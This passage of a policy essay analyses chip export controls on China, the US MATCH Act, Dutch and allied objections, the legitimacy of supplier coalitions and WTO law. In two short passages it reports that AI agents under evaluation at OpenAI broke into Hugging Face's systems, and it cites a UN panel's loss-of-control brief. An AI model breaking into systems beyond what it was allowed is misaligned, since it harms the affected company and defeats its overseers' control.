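A buyer can also switch to domestic products before they are as good as foreign ones. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Beijing was telling chipmakers to buy at least half the equipment for new production lines from Chinese suppliers. Beijing has also limited purchases of Nvidia's H200 for similar reasons. China gives up some performance with such policies, but they weaken a supplier's bargaining power well before Chinese products catch up, because a threat to withhold goods means little to a government that is already turning them away.

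Stockpiling gives China more time. When governments announce a control in advance, Chinese factories have reason to buy and suppliers have reason to deliver before it takes effect, as the record imports of 2023 showed. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, wrote to the secretary of state in April 2026 that ASML planned to begin shipping some DUV machines to China as early as the autumn, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Must Engage Dutch on Chip Tool Sales, House China Chair Warns* (2026).

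A stockpile of chipmaking machines is less useful than a stockpile of chips, because the machines need constant maintenance. ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at their customers' factories to calibrate the machines and replace parts. Some experts told ChinaTalk that without this help all the machines would stop working within a year.

ChinaTalk doubts that the effect would be so drastic. Both companies recruit their field engineers in China, and those engineers could stay and work for the factories at higher pay. Parts would be harder to replace. The laser that provides a DUV machine's light wears out, and replacements normally come from ASML's subsidiary Cymer or from Gigaphoton in Japan, though a Chinese company, Beijing RSLaser, might be able to supply them. Nobody seems to know how well these substitutes would work. If the machines failed, China might make few advanced chips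 for several years, but if they kept running, the allies would have used up their influence over the installed machines and gained little.

### Whether better algorithms make the chips matter less

Critics of chip controls point out that developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. They usually cite DeepSeek, a Chinese company that reported training its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, chips that Nvidia had weakened to meet the American limits of 2022. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has nevertheless described the ban on advanced chips as a bigger problem for the company than money.

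In their 2023 paper *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown distinguish two effects of greater efficiency. The "access effect" lets more developers afford a given level of ability, while the "performance effect" lets the developers with the most chips use the same improvements to reach higher levels. Greater efficiency therefore undermines controls meant to keep a particular ability from a rival permanently, but it does not remove the leaders' advantage.

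A rough calculation shows how much time a chip advantage buys. Suppose a rival has a tenth of the leader's compute, and that for both sides compute and algorithmic efficiency grow at the rates Epoch AI estimated, 3.3-fold and threefold a year. Each side's effective compute then grows about tenfold a year, and the rival reaches the leader's present level after

log 10 ÷ log (3 × 3.3) ≈ 1 year.

If controls froze a rival's hardware completely, the rival would need about 2.1 years to reach the leader's present level, and the gap would keep widening. If algorithms improved tenfold a year instead, a rival whose hardware was still growing would be only about eight months behind.

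The calculation assumes that improvements spread to everyone immediately, so it overstates the rival's progress when leading developers keep their methods secret. Even so, it suggests that members of a chip coalition give up billions in sales for a lead of perhaps a year or two. That lead may be very valuable if the leaders spend the time on safety, and much less so if they spend it racing one another. Faster progress in algorithms makes cooperation less valuable to each member, so it lowers C in the model even if nobody breaks a promise.

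### What the MATCH Act demands

The name stands for Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware. Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Republican, introduced the bill on 2 April 2026 with bipartisan support. Senators Pete Ricketts, Andy Kim, Jim Risch and Chuck Schumer introduced a Senate version, *S. 4281* (U.S. Senate, 2026), on 13 April. It puts more emphasis on incentives for allies, according to ChinaTalk, but is otherwise much the same.

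The 27 March draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026) would first give officials from the Commerce and State departments 60 days to identify chipmaking equipment that China and other "countries of concern" cannot make in high volume at a quality comparable to the market leader's. The officials would also list the Chinese factories to be cut off. Meanwhile, they would ask the allied countries that make such equipment to stop selling it to China and to stop servicing machines in the listed factories.

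On day 150 the officials would have to certify to Congress that every allied supplier had adopted these controls, or name the governments that had not. Washington would then claim jurisdiction over the named countries' exports of the listed equipment, on the ground that the machines contain American parts or chips made with American tools. The officials could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if an ally was taking "concrete, verifiable steps". They could lift the American controls after an ally matched them, and would have to restore them if the ally later weakened its rules. The draft excluded factories in China that foreign companies already owned and ran, and the law would expire after five years.

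Japan's export controls took effect 177 days after the understanding of 27 January 2023, and the Dutch controls took effect after 217 days. Both governments would have missed a 150-day deadline but met a 240-day one.

The March draft covered all immersion DUV machines "regardless of overlay", so the thresholds of 1.50 and 2.40 nanometres that the Dutch and American governments had spent two years adjusting would no longer matter. Its definition of servicing included remote help, software updates, training and troubleshooting as well as repairs.

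Pushback from allies and American companies soon narrowed the bill. The substitute that Baumgartner offered in mid-April dropped the ban on selling cryogenic etching tools anywhere in China, which spared Lam Research and its Japanese competitor Tokyo Electron, according to Reuters' *US Bill Targeting Chinese Chipmaking Scaled Back Under Pressure* (2026). It kept the ban on immersion DUV machines and still barred foreign firms from selling to those factories of SMIC and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC that American firms may not supply.

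| Provision | Draft of 27 March | Later versions | Source for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV sales to China | Refused for the whole country | Unchanged | Reuters |
| Cryogenic etching tools | Refused for the whole country | Countrywide ban removed | Reuters |
| Servicing in listed factories | Licence required, with a policy of denial | Licence required, without a policy of denial | Reuters |
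| Time for allies to match | 150 days, plus one extension of up to 90 | 150 days | Faisal |

Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, describes the same arrangement for servicing in December, under which companies such as ASML need American permission. Dutch newspapers still call it a ban. The difference matters to anyone who hopes to attach conditions to supply. A ban on servicing uses up the suppliers' influence in one step, whereas each renewal of a licence could depend on what the factory does. But nothing in the bill would stop officials from refusing every application, so the Dutch have some reason to fear that licensing will amount to a ban.

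In June, Baumgartner filed an amendment in the U.S. House of Representatives that would have officials review whether parts such as DUV light sources and optics also count as chokepoints. The review would help settle whether Cymer and Gigaphoton could keep sending lasers to Chinese factories after ASML's engineers left.

### The allies' response

Dutch ministers have lobbied against the bill all year. By late June, cabinet members had visited Washington twice in a short period, and the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, left irritated, according to NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026). The Netherlands also joined Pax Silica that month, partly hoping to show Congress that it was a reliable partner and that ASML needed no further restrictions.

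This did not work. In November the Dutch government formally rejected the bill, citing sovereignty and the economic risk to ASML (IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026)). On 26 November Sjoerdsma told parliament that the restrictions went "far, far too far" and that the country "will not be dictated to", but also that the cabinet was preparing for the bill to pass. In early December the prime minister, Rob Jetten, announced a direct appeal to Congress, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026), and Sjoerdsma cut short a visit to Qatar to spend two days in Washington.

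"The Netherlands decides its own export control policy," he said, according to Darroch. The Dutch government could say the same of its 2023 order, but a published American deadline would make that claim much harder to defend, even if the resulting Dutch rules were similar.

The European Commission supports the Dutch. In early December the trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that allies should agree on export restrictions through consultation rather than impose them on one another. Sjoerdsma is working with Brussels because the bill would affect the whole EU.

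Japan has as much at stake in equipment as the Netherlands. The bill could affect Canon, Nikon and Tokyo Electron, and a servicing rule would hit Tokyo Electron because it services etching and deposition tools in Chinese factories. But Japan gained from the April changes, and its Chinese customers have better domestic substitutes for its products than for ASML's. Japan may therefore have less to gain than the Netherlands from resisting the remaining provisions, and more reason to worry that lost customers would never return.

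China objected too. A spokesman for its embassy in Washington accused the United States of coercing other countries into a "technological blockade".

### Whether Congress will pass it

The American plan is to attach the bill to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence law that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. By mid-July, it and two related bills were in a package of amendments to the Senate's version (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026). The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved its own versions of all three. Chalfant reported in August that conservative groups were urging House leaders to keep the bills in the final text (*Right-leaning US groups push chip curbs*, 2026).

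Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported that Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the bills for the first time on 3 December. Faisal wrote that Scott's was the last approval the sponsors needed. But on 8 December IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator, considered the MATCH Act too broad and said it might have to wait until the following year if Congress could not amend it in time.

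The reports are compatible, because Scott's approval allowed negotiators to put the bill into the defence package, while Gallego was describing a dispute over the bill's wording that could still keep it out. Darroch, writing on 7 December, expected a vote later that month. As of 8 December Congress had not passed the bill. If the president signed it in the last week of December, the 150 days would end in late May 2027.

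A delay would probably not kill the bill. Republicans would no longer control Congress, but Schumer and Kim, who sponsored the Senate version, are Democrats, and Gallego expects enough support to continue restricting exports of advanced chip technology to China. A delay would also give the allies more time to negotiate and Chinese factories more time to buy.

The two companion bills concern chips rather than the machines that make them:

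- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell, one generation ahead of the H200, to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. It would also give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips, and it targets Chinese companies' remote use of chips abroad.
- The Chip Security Act would require exporters to use tracking or inventory checks that can show whether a chip has been diverted.

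*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a post by a blogger who claims no legal expertise, describes two weaknesses in the text that the House committee approved in March. The text allowed "periodic" inspections, which need not be random, so a company could move incriminating items off-site before the auditors arrived. It also gave the Commerce Department up to a year to introduce the first requirements. The department could choose better methods and act sooner, but the bill does not oblige it to. Nvidia has said it will require smaller cloud companies outside the United States to install its tracking software, which used to be optional.

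These bills would make American policy more durable in one respect, because a president could not reverse a statute by letter, as the Trump administration reversed its position on the H20. Public opinion also favours limits. IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026) cites a Ronald Reagan Institute survey in which 57 percent of Americans supported strict limits on sales of the most advanced AI chips to China and 36 percent opposed them. However, the March draft of the MATCH Act expires after five years and the Blackwell ban could end after 18 months, so ChinaTalk overstates the case when it calls the act's controls "almost immutable". Both periods are short compared with the time a government needs to plan a chip industry.

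### Does pressure hold the group together?

Supporters of the bill argue that voluntary matching has been tried for long enough. American firms have been losing Chinese business to Dutch and Japanese competitors since 2022. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that backs the bill, says equal rules would end that disadvantage and stop Beijing from evading controls through front companies. On this view, pressure makes the group more stable because no member's companies would profit from another member's restraint. Some evidence supports this view. In 2024 the Dutch adopted the American overlay limit to recover control over their own licences, and the former officials Dylan interviewed doubted that the Netherlands would have acted on the same schedule without pressure.

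Opponents expect partners to remove American parts. Under the ordinary de minimis rule, a company benefits from cutting its American content below 25 percent, but the MATCH Act would have no such threshold. Removing only some American parts would therefore not help. To remove them all, ASML would have to replace Cymer's light sources and nearly every chip in its machines, which it could hardly do within five years. A newer company, or a government planning for the 2030s, might still decide to avoid American parts from the start.

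The more immediate danger is that allied governments would resist. In 1982 the Reagan administration ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a gas pipeline from the Soviet Union. European governments told the companies to continue, and Washington withdrew the order within months. ChinaTalk argues that the comparison is weak. The United States has been negotiating over chip equipment for years, the allies already accept some of its claims to jurisdiction, and the pipeline mattered more to Europe's security than sales to China do.

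Those are good reasons to doubt that the Netherlands would order ASML to defy Washington. A 1996 EU regulation forbids European companies to comply with certain American sanctions laws, and the EU could add the MATCH Act to the list. But ASML would then have to break either European or American law, and it cannot build its machines without American parts.

The model shows why both sides can be partly right. The table below starts from the invented figures used earlier, and each row changes one thing from the row above.

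| Change | C | D | P | Threshold | Effective weight | Does the ally cooperate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.72 | Yes |
| The Chinese market grows | 3 | 9 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.72 | No |
| Washington threatens penalties | 3 | 9 | −1 | 0.60 | 0.72 | Yes |
| Washington also demands an end to servicing | 2 | 9 | −1 | 0.70 | 0.72 | Yes, barely |
| China replaces the tools faster (25% a year) | 2 | 9 | −1 | 0.70 | 0.68 | No |

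A threat holds the group together at first by making it more painful to leave. But larger demands make staying less rewarding, and a cut-off gives China more reason to replace the ally's products. Pressure therefore works best when the demands are modest and the product is hard to copy. Immersion lithography is harder to copy than etching, which is one reason the narrower April bill is more likely to last than the March draft.

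Willing members would matter more to a coalition for AI safety than they do to a ban. The United States can make ASML apply for an American licence, but it cannot as easily make the Dutch government share what its inspectors learn, report its own mistakes or suggest a better safety test. The Dutch government joined Pax Silica to win goodwill but faced the same bill six months later, so it has less reason to do any of these things voluntarily.

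## Who has the right to decide, and who is left out?

Governments that control chokepoints can decide who receives advanced chips, but most of the people affected have no vote, are given few published reasons and have nowhere to appeal. A coalition for AI safety could still earn the right to decide if it reduced dangers that no wider body can reduce and let outsiders check its work. Present arrangements serve other aims and meet few of these conditions.

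### A standard for judging a small group

An institution can claim authority because the people bound by its rules had a say in making them, or because the rules solve problems those people care about. The political scientist Fritz Scharpf called the first input legitimacy and the second output legitimacy. A chip group offers non-members no say, so its defenders point to its results. But the group holds most of the evidence about those results, and doubters cannot easily check it.

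*The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) combines the two approaches. It defines a legitimate institution as one that has the right to make rules and penalize those who break them. Outsiders then have moral reasons to comply, or at least not to interfere, even when they dislike a particular rule.

They reject three simpler tests. Requiring every state's consent would give tyrannies a veto. Requiring the consent of democracies is a better starting point, but a weak democracy that cannot afford to stay out has not freely consented, and democratic governments tend to neglect foreigners. Requiring a worldwide democracy asks for something that does not exist. They propose a set of conditions instead:

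| Condition | What it requires | Question for a chip-supply group |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal moral acceptability | The institution does not persist in violating the least disputed human rights, such as physical security and subsistence | Do refusals cut off hospitals or other essential services? |
| Comparative benefit | It provides benefits people could not otherwise get, and no feasible alternative would do much better | Does it make frontier AI safer than national rules or a wider body would? |
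| Institutional integrity | Its conduct matches its stated goals and procedures | Do members apply the conditions to allies and to their own companies? |
| Accountability | Somebody can compare its conduct with a standard and impose a cost for failure, and outsiders can contest the standard | Who can check a refusal against the rules? |
| Openness | Outsiders can get usable information and public reasons for the most important decisions | Can a refused buyer find out why? |

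Institutions can meet these conditions to different degrees. Buchanan and Keohane accept that an institution might fail a condition and still be legitimate if no feasible alternative exists, the outlook without it is grim, and it is able and willing to correct the fault. They treat openness as a substitute for evidence that outsiders cannot gather themselves. If an institution persistently withholds the information needed to judge it, they presume it is illegitimate, so an unpublished understanding starts out with that presumption against it.

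Buchanan and Keohane had bodies such as the World Trade Organization (WTO) in mind, so a trade minister could object that their standard does not apply to a chip group, in which a few governments only decide what their own firms may export, as any government may. The objection is fair when a government simply declines to sell. It is much weaker when several governments supply chips only to buyers who follow their instructions, because they are then making rules for foreigners and penalizing those who break them.

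### What excluded states object to

Developing countries have made this kind of complaint about nuclear suppliers for decades. Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to help "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment and information. States without nuclear weapons accepted the treaty partly for that promise. The Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc of about 120 mostly developing countries, has repeatedly accused exporters of breaking it. At their 2003 summit in Kuala Lumpur, its leaders protested against "undue restrictions" on exports of peaceful technology and asked for universal rules that all states would negotiate.

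The suppliers reply that the right in Article IV depends on obeying the treaty's ban on weapons, and that their conditions are a way of checking this. They weakened that argument in 2008, when they gave India, which had never signed the treaty, access that other states had earned by signing. The complaint had some effect. In 1995 the treaty's members called for more transparency in nuclear export controls, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group later held seminars for non-members in Vienna and New York, but it did not offer them a vote.

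No treaty entitles any state to AI chips, so excluded states cannot accuse the suppliers of breaking one. But governments have used the same language in texts on other technologies. In December 2021 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution that repeated the complaint about undue restrictions, and most Western governments voted against it. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, China opposed "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' development of AI. In July 2024 the General Assembly adopted another Chinese resolution, with American support, that called for helping developing countries build AI capacity and for a "non-discriminatory" business environment.

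China has an obvious interest in this position as the main target of chip controls, and it has restricted exports of gallium and other minerals in response. Countries that only want to buy chips have a stronger case, because refusals harm them and they also share the risks of models that others train. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a UN body of 40 experts, examined an incident in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to its *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), such a local failure could spread across national borders.

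Malaysia shows how little say a buyer has. It has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). After the United States imposed its new licensing rule on Malaysia and four other countries in November 2026, trade minister Johari Abdul Ghani told data-centre operators to comply. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that his government planned to notify 117 approved projects once Washington officially communicated its requirements.

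Two weeks later Johari told parliament that Malaysia was struggling to enforce the rules because it lacked proper records of who was buying the chips. He had asked Washington for the importers' names, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026).

On the same day, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament he would accept that American companies could send the chips they make in Malaysia only to the United States, but he would not stop Chinese or other foreign companies from investing there and producing for their own markets. "We have no other choice", he said, if Malaysia wants to advance its semiconductor industry (The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026)). Buchanan and Keohane would not count that as free consent. The condition Anwar described covers chips made in Malaysia, whereas the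 published rule covers chips shipped to companies there, so the two governments may be settling some terms outside the rule.

Brazil is on the same list. The Commerce Department cited a high risk of illegal diversion to China through all five countries, but it never explained why it grouped Brazil with four Southeast Asian hubs, as The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) points out. The newsletter suspects the reason is a project under construction in the port of Pecém. According to Queiroz (2026), in *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil por suspeita de desvio*, the rule could affect private data centres and a supercomputer that the Brazilian government wants to buy, and Washington will decide each licence by its own security criteria. Officials may have intelligence about Brazil that they cannot publish, but they could still have given a general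 reason, which Brazil's government could then have answered.

China's foreign ministry called the rule "long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The United States acted alone. If four other supplier governments had joined it, the rule would have had more countries behind it but no more consent from the five countries subject to it.

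### What a parliament cannot see

The Dutch constitution requires parliament to approve treaties before they bind the country. The January 2023 understanding was not a treaty, and the trade minister carried it out by ministerial order, so parliament voted on neither the understanding nor the order.

Members of parliament could still ask questions. Derk Jan Eppink asked about horse-trading over licences, but he had no text of the understanding to compare with the minister's assurances. Dutch ministers must give members of parliament the information they request unless it would harm the interest of the state, and a minister could argue that breaking an ally's confidence would cause such harm.

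Buchanan and Keohane divide accountability into a standard, information about whether an institution meets it, and the power to penalize the institution if it doesn't. The Dutch parliament had the power, since it can dismiss a minister, and some of the information, because the government published its 2023 order. But it lacked the standard, because nobody outside the government knew what the Netherlands had agreed to do.

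By contrast, in the debate over the MATCH Act on 26 November 2026, the current trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, warned members of the Dutch parliament that ASML might be unable to do any business in China if the American bill became law, as Quell reports. Congress publishes its bills, so members could check his warning against the text. They have thus been able to examine an American proposal more closely than an understanding their own government reached.

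Publishing the 2023 terms might have brought Chinese retaliation, which would have hurt Dutch voters too. But ministers could have informed parliament without making the terms public. A small Dutch parliamentary committee already receives confidential briefings on the intelligence services, and ministers could have briefed a similar group on the understanding.

Courts also offer limited help. A Dutch company can challenge a refused licence in court, but when ASML cancelled shipments at Washington's request in 2023, it still held valid licences, so there was no refusal to challenge. In the United States, the Export Control Reform Act exempts the Commerce Department's export decisions from the general law that lets companies sue federal agencies. The department does not have to invite public comment before issuing a rule either. Companies can still bring constitutional claims, but those are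 harder to win.

### Whether trade law offers a remedy

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which binds all WTO members, is the closest thing to a promise of access to chips. Article I requires each member to treat exports to all the others alike, and Article XI bans most export restrictions other than duties. On 12 December 2022 China complained to the WTO that the American chip controls broke both articles. It later widened the complaint, most recently in January 2025. China also argues that the United States compels other countries to follow its controls and offers affected companies no prompt and impartial review of decisions on services.

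China's WTO case against the United States has not moved beyond consultations, the talks that come before a panel of judges. The US trade office lists it as pending in *Measures on Certain Semiconductor and other Products, and Related Services and Technologies*. In January 2023, the United States told China that national security is a political matter the WTO cannot review.

It relies on Article XXI, the security exception, which lets a member take action it "considers necessary" to protect its "essential security interests" if the action falls into certain categories. Two of these categories could apply to chips. One covers trade in arms and in other goods that supply a military establishment, and the other covers action taken in war or another "emergency in international relations".

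For 70 years governments mostly treated this exception as beyond review. When Czechoslovakia challenged American export licences in 1949, the members rejected its complaint by 17 votes to 1 without examining whether the licences were discriminatory. WTO panels began to judge the exception only in 2019. Jaffe (2026), in *Export Controls Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*, reviews their rulings:

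| Dispute | Measure | Ruling on the security exception |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine against Russia, 2019 | Russian limits on Ukrainian goods in transit | Accepted |
| Qatar against Saudi Arabia, 2020 | Saudi failure to protect Qatari broadcasts from piracy | Accepted for limits on Qataris' access to legal help; rejected for the failure to prosecute |
| Hong Kong against the United States, 2022 | A requirement to label Hong Kong goods as Chinese | Rejected, because there was no emergency |
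| China and three others against the United States, 2022 | Duties on steel and aluminium | Rejected, because there was no emergency |

A panel on chips would probably first ask whether the controls break the ordinary rules. It would then check whether the United States had acted in good faith and whether the controls were plausibly linked to its security. Finally, it would decide for itself whether the facts fit one of the categories. Jaffe expects the United States to show good faith easily but to struggle to prove an emergency. The category on military supplies looks more promising for the United States, especially since Reuters reported in 2024 that the Chinese military had acquired Nvidia chips despite the ban. No panel has interpreted that category, and Jaffe calls the whole dispute "a close call".

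China would gain little from winning a WTO case. The WTO's appeal court has been unable to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States blocked the appointment of judges, so a country that loses can appeal and keep the ruling from becoming binding. The United States did this on 24 February 2026 after it lost a case to China over clean-energy tax credits, according to South Centre's *The IRA Panel Ruling and the Crisis of WTO Reform* (2026).

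Safety conditions would be harder to defend under Article XXI than a plain military embargo. Testing a civilian company's model has little to do with military supplies, and a general worry about dangerous models is hardly an emergency between states. Article XX fits better because it allows measures necessary to protect human life or health, as long as governments do not discriminate arbitrarily in applying them.

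A group that spared its own developers would have trouble meeting that condition. In 2014 the United States, the EU and Japan won a case against China's limits on rare-earth exports. China had defended the limits as conservation, but the WTO found that it had not placed comparable limits on its own industry. The same reasoning would favour a chip group that published its safety rules and applied them at home. A secret promise to refuse one country's applications would be much harder to justify under Article I, although a complainant might never be able to prove it existed.

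### The case for acting without everyone

The best argument for a small group is that nobody else can act. The suppliers can change their licensing rules within months, whereas no universal body has agreed on any limit on frontier AI. If a coalition stops a developer from losing control of a dangerous system, people in every country are safer, whether or not their governments joined. Buchanan and Keohane's exception for cases with no feasible alternative seems to fit this situation. They also think weak states generally have less to fear from powerful states that dominate an institution than from powerful states acting outside one. By that reasoning, even a lopsided chip group with known rules could be better for Malaysia than a series of American letters and regulations.

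The UN's record partly supports this argument. By a resolution of 26 August 2025, the General Assembly created the scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance open to all member states. The panel first met on 3 March 2026 and published a preliminary report on 1 July. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the report covered seven areas, from the economy to human rights, and the panel warned that by the time policymakers have clear evidence, it may be too late to act on it. On 21 September, the panel published a brief on that summer's Hugging Face breach, in which it found that stopping this incident gave no assurance that people could keep more capable agents under control.

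A universal body can therefore assess evidence quickly, but the resolution gives neither the panel nor the Global Dialogue the power to make binding rules. It asks the panel for assessments that are relevant to policy but do not prescribe it. The first Dialogue was due in Geneva the week after the preliminary report, and the resolution provides for a summary by its co-chairs. By late 2026, neither body had set a limit on training or had any authority to inspect developers or withhold chips.

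The strength of UN bodies is that governments outside the supply chain have some reason to trust them. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for 134 developing countries, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that a UN panel on AI needs both political legitimacy and scientific credibility, and that institutions lose their authority when they fail to balance the two. A chip group has the means to enforce a rule but lacks broadly accepted authority to make one.

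The defence of small groups has weak points. Speed helps safety only if governments use it for safety, and the suppliers have so far acted fastest to deny chips to China. Whether everyone benefits also depends on the coalition's aim. If it prevents a disaster, Brazil gains as much as the Netherlands. If it preserves an American lead over China, Brazil may gain nothing, but it still has to apply for licences. Even when the aim is safety, the burden is uneven, because members would probably exempt one another.

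Under the condition of comparative benefit, the group's argument from necessity also weakens once a better alternative becomes feasible and switching to it would not be too burdensome. Members could acknowledge this by having their rules expire on a set date unless they renew them after a public review.

### Remedies short of a treaty

The members could publish the general reason for each restriction along with the conditions for supply. Buchanan and Keohane suggest adapting a procedure from domestic law in which an agency publishes a draft, invites comments and then answers them. The November 2026 rule was an "interim final rule", which takes effect before the agency has answered any comments. A chip group could take comments first on ordinary safety conditions and keep the faster procedure for urgent cases. It could also draw its definitions of dangerous behaviour from the UN panel's findings,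 so that its standard would not come only from the suppliers.

Some information needs to go to particular governments instead of the public. A group that expects Malaysia to catch chip smugglers has to tell Malaysia who is importing the chips.

Under open accession, any country that met the conditions could buy on the same terms as a founding member. New participants would not have to be given a veto over the rules, like the one Russia has used to block new controls in the Wassenaar Arrangement. They could have the right to buy and to be consulted, while a smaller group kept the power to update technical thresholds. Many countries could not afford to evaluate models or audit data centres, so the conditions would exclude poor countries in practice unless the founders paid for some of this work.

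Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, argues that outsiders cannot easily understand how advanced models work, so trust depends on the institutions that certify and audit them. Tran expects technically capable countries such as South Korea, Singapore and India to gain influence by doing this work for rival powers. They would be more credible to many buyers than American officials. But South Korea sells memory for AI chips, and Singapore's companies need American licences to import those chips, so an auditor from either country might not look independent.

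A supplier group could apply the benefit-sharing proposed in *Chips for Peace* by reserving some computing power for public research in countries outside the group, or by promptly warning those countries about dangerous model behaviour. Reserving a quota for public projects would cost little compared with commercial sales and would address a concern like Brazil's about its federal supercomputer.

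The UN Security Council offers a precedent for reviewing decisions that rest on secret evidence. It used to freeze the assets of suspected terrorists without giving them an independent hearing. In 2008 the European Court of Justice struck down the EU measure that applied such a freeze to Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, partly because he had not been told the evidence against him. In 2009 the Council created an ombudsperson who collects information from governments, hears the person concerned and reports to the sanctions committee. Since 2011 the ombudsperson's recommendation to remove a name has taken effect after 60 days unless the committee unanimously rejects it or a member refers the case to the full Council.

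A company on the US Entity List can ask for removal, but the officials who decide come from the same departments that put it there. A chip group could appoint reviewers, some from non-member countries, to read the confidential file on a refused buyer and publish a short opinion. The opinion need not be binding, because a government that ignored it would still have to explain why. Reviewers would slow decisions, so urgent refusals would have to take effect before the review, and they might leak trade secrets. Washington is likely to resist this remedy more than the others, since it told China at the WTO that outsiders may not judge its security decisions.

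## Can a group without China make frontier AI safer?

A group without China could make much of frontier AI safer by restraining developers in its own member states, because most leading developers are American. It has not yet tried this. Its controls instead target China, which has the second-largest AI industry and whose cooperation is necessary for several safety goals.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, found that about 75 percent of the computing power in known large AI clusters was in the United States and 15 percent was in China. Rules for the US clusters would cover most frontier training. But a single developer anywhere can publish the weights of a dangerous model, and no supplier can recall them. Developers who slow down for safety also want assurance that a rival will not use the time to overtake them.

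### China is a chokepoint state too

On 4 April 2025, two days after Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, China's commerce ministry began requiring export licences for seven rare-earth metals and the magnets that contain them. Deposits exist in many countries, but Chinese plants do about nine-tenths of the refining, and a new refinery takes years to build. Small amounts of dysprosium and terbium keep a magnet strong when it gets hot, so makers of car motors, missiles and precision machinery depend on them. In May Ford closed a plant in Chicago for a week because it was short of magnets.

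On 9 October 2025 the ministry extended its controls to five more metals and, following the American method, to goods made abroad. From December, a foreign company would have needed a Chinese licence to export any product in which controlled Chinese rare earths made up 0.1 percent or more of the value. Officials would have reviewed sales for making chips at 14 nanometres or below case by case. The rule could have covered ASML's machines, much as the American de minimis rule had in 2023.

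Ten days before the Chinese announcement, Washington had extended the Entity List's restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed firms. Trump responded to Beijing by threatening 100 percent tariffs. On 30 October he and Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea, and agreed that each side would suspend its newest export controls for a year. China kept the licensing requirements it had introduced in April, and the United States kept its chip controls. Rare-earth supplies were still in dispute when the two leaders met in November 2026, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026).

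The Netherlands was meanwhile in a separate dispute over Nexperia, a Nijmegen chipmaker owned by the Chinese company Wingtech. Nexperia makes simple, cheap parts such as diodes and transistors, and carmakers use hundreds of them in each vehicle. Wingtech was on the Entity List, so the new American ownership rule would have covered Nexperia too. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, used a 1952 law on the supply of essential goods to take the power to block company decisions. He said he feared that production and know-how would leave Europe. A court in Amsterdam suspended the company's Chinese chief executive. Its ruling cited minutes of a June meeting in which American officials had warned that he would almost certainly have to go if Nexperia was to avoid their restrictions.

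On 4 October China banned exports from Nexperia's plant in Dongguan, which packages about 70 percent of the company's chips. By the end of the month Honda had stopped work at a factory in Mexico. Other firms make similar parts, but a carmaker has to test and approve a replacement before using it, so the plant was a chokepoint for a few months even though its products are easy to copy.

On 1 November the White House announced that China would let the exports resume as part of the Busan deal, and on 19 November Karremans suspended his order. The Dutch had acted under their own law and their industry had lost supplies as a result, but the United States and China settled the dispute.

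### Bargaining when both sides can cut supply

Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye's *Power and Interdependence* (1977) distinguishes sensitivity, how badly a cut-off hurts at first, from vulnerability, how much it still hurts once a country has adjusted. Chips and rare earths differ in this way. A factory without rare-earth magnets stops within weeks, but other countries can build refineries in a few years. A country without advanced lithography machines falls behind slowly, but the machines take much longer to replace.

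Some invented numbers show why this matters. Suppose a complete cut-off costs the American side 10 a month for two years, while it builds refineries, and 2 a month after that. It costs China 4 a month throughout. After one year the Americans have lost 120 and the Chinese 48. The totals become equal after m months, where

240 + 2 × (m − 24) = 4m,

so m = 96, or eight years. A president who has to face voters within two years will want to settle, even though the United States would come out ahead in a long enough contest. In October 2025 Washington agreed to suspend its ownership rule about a month after issuing it.

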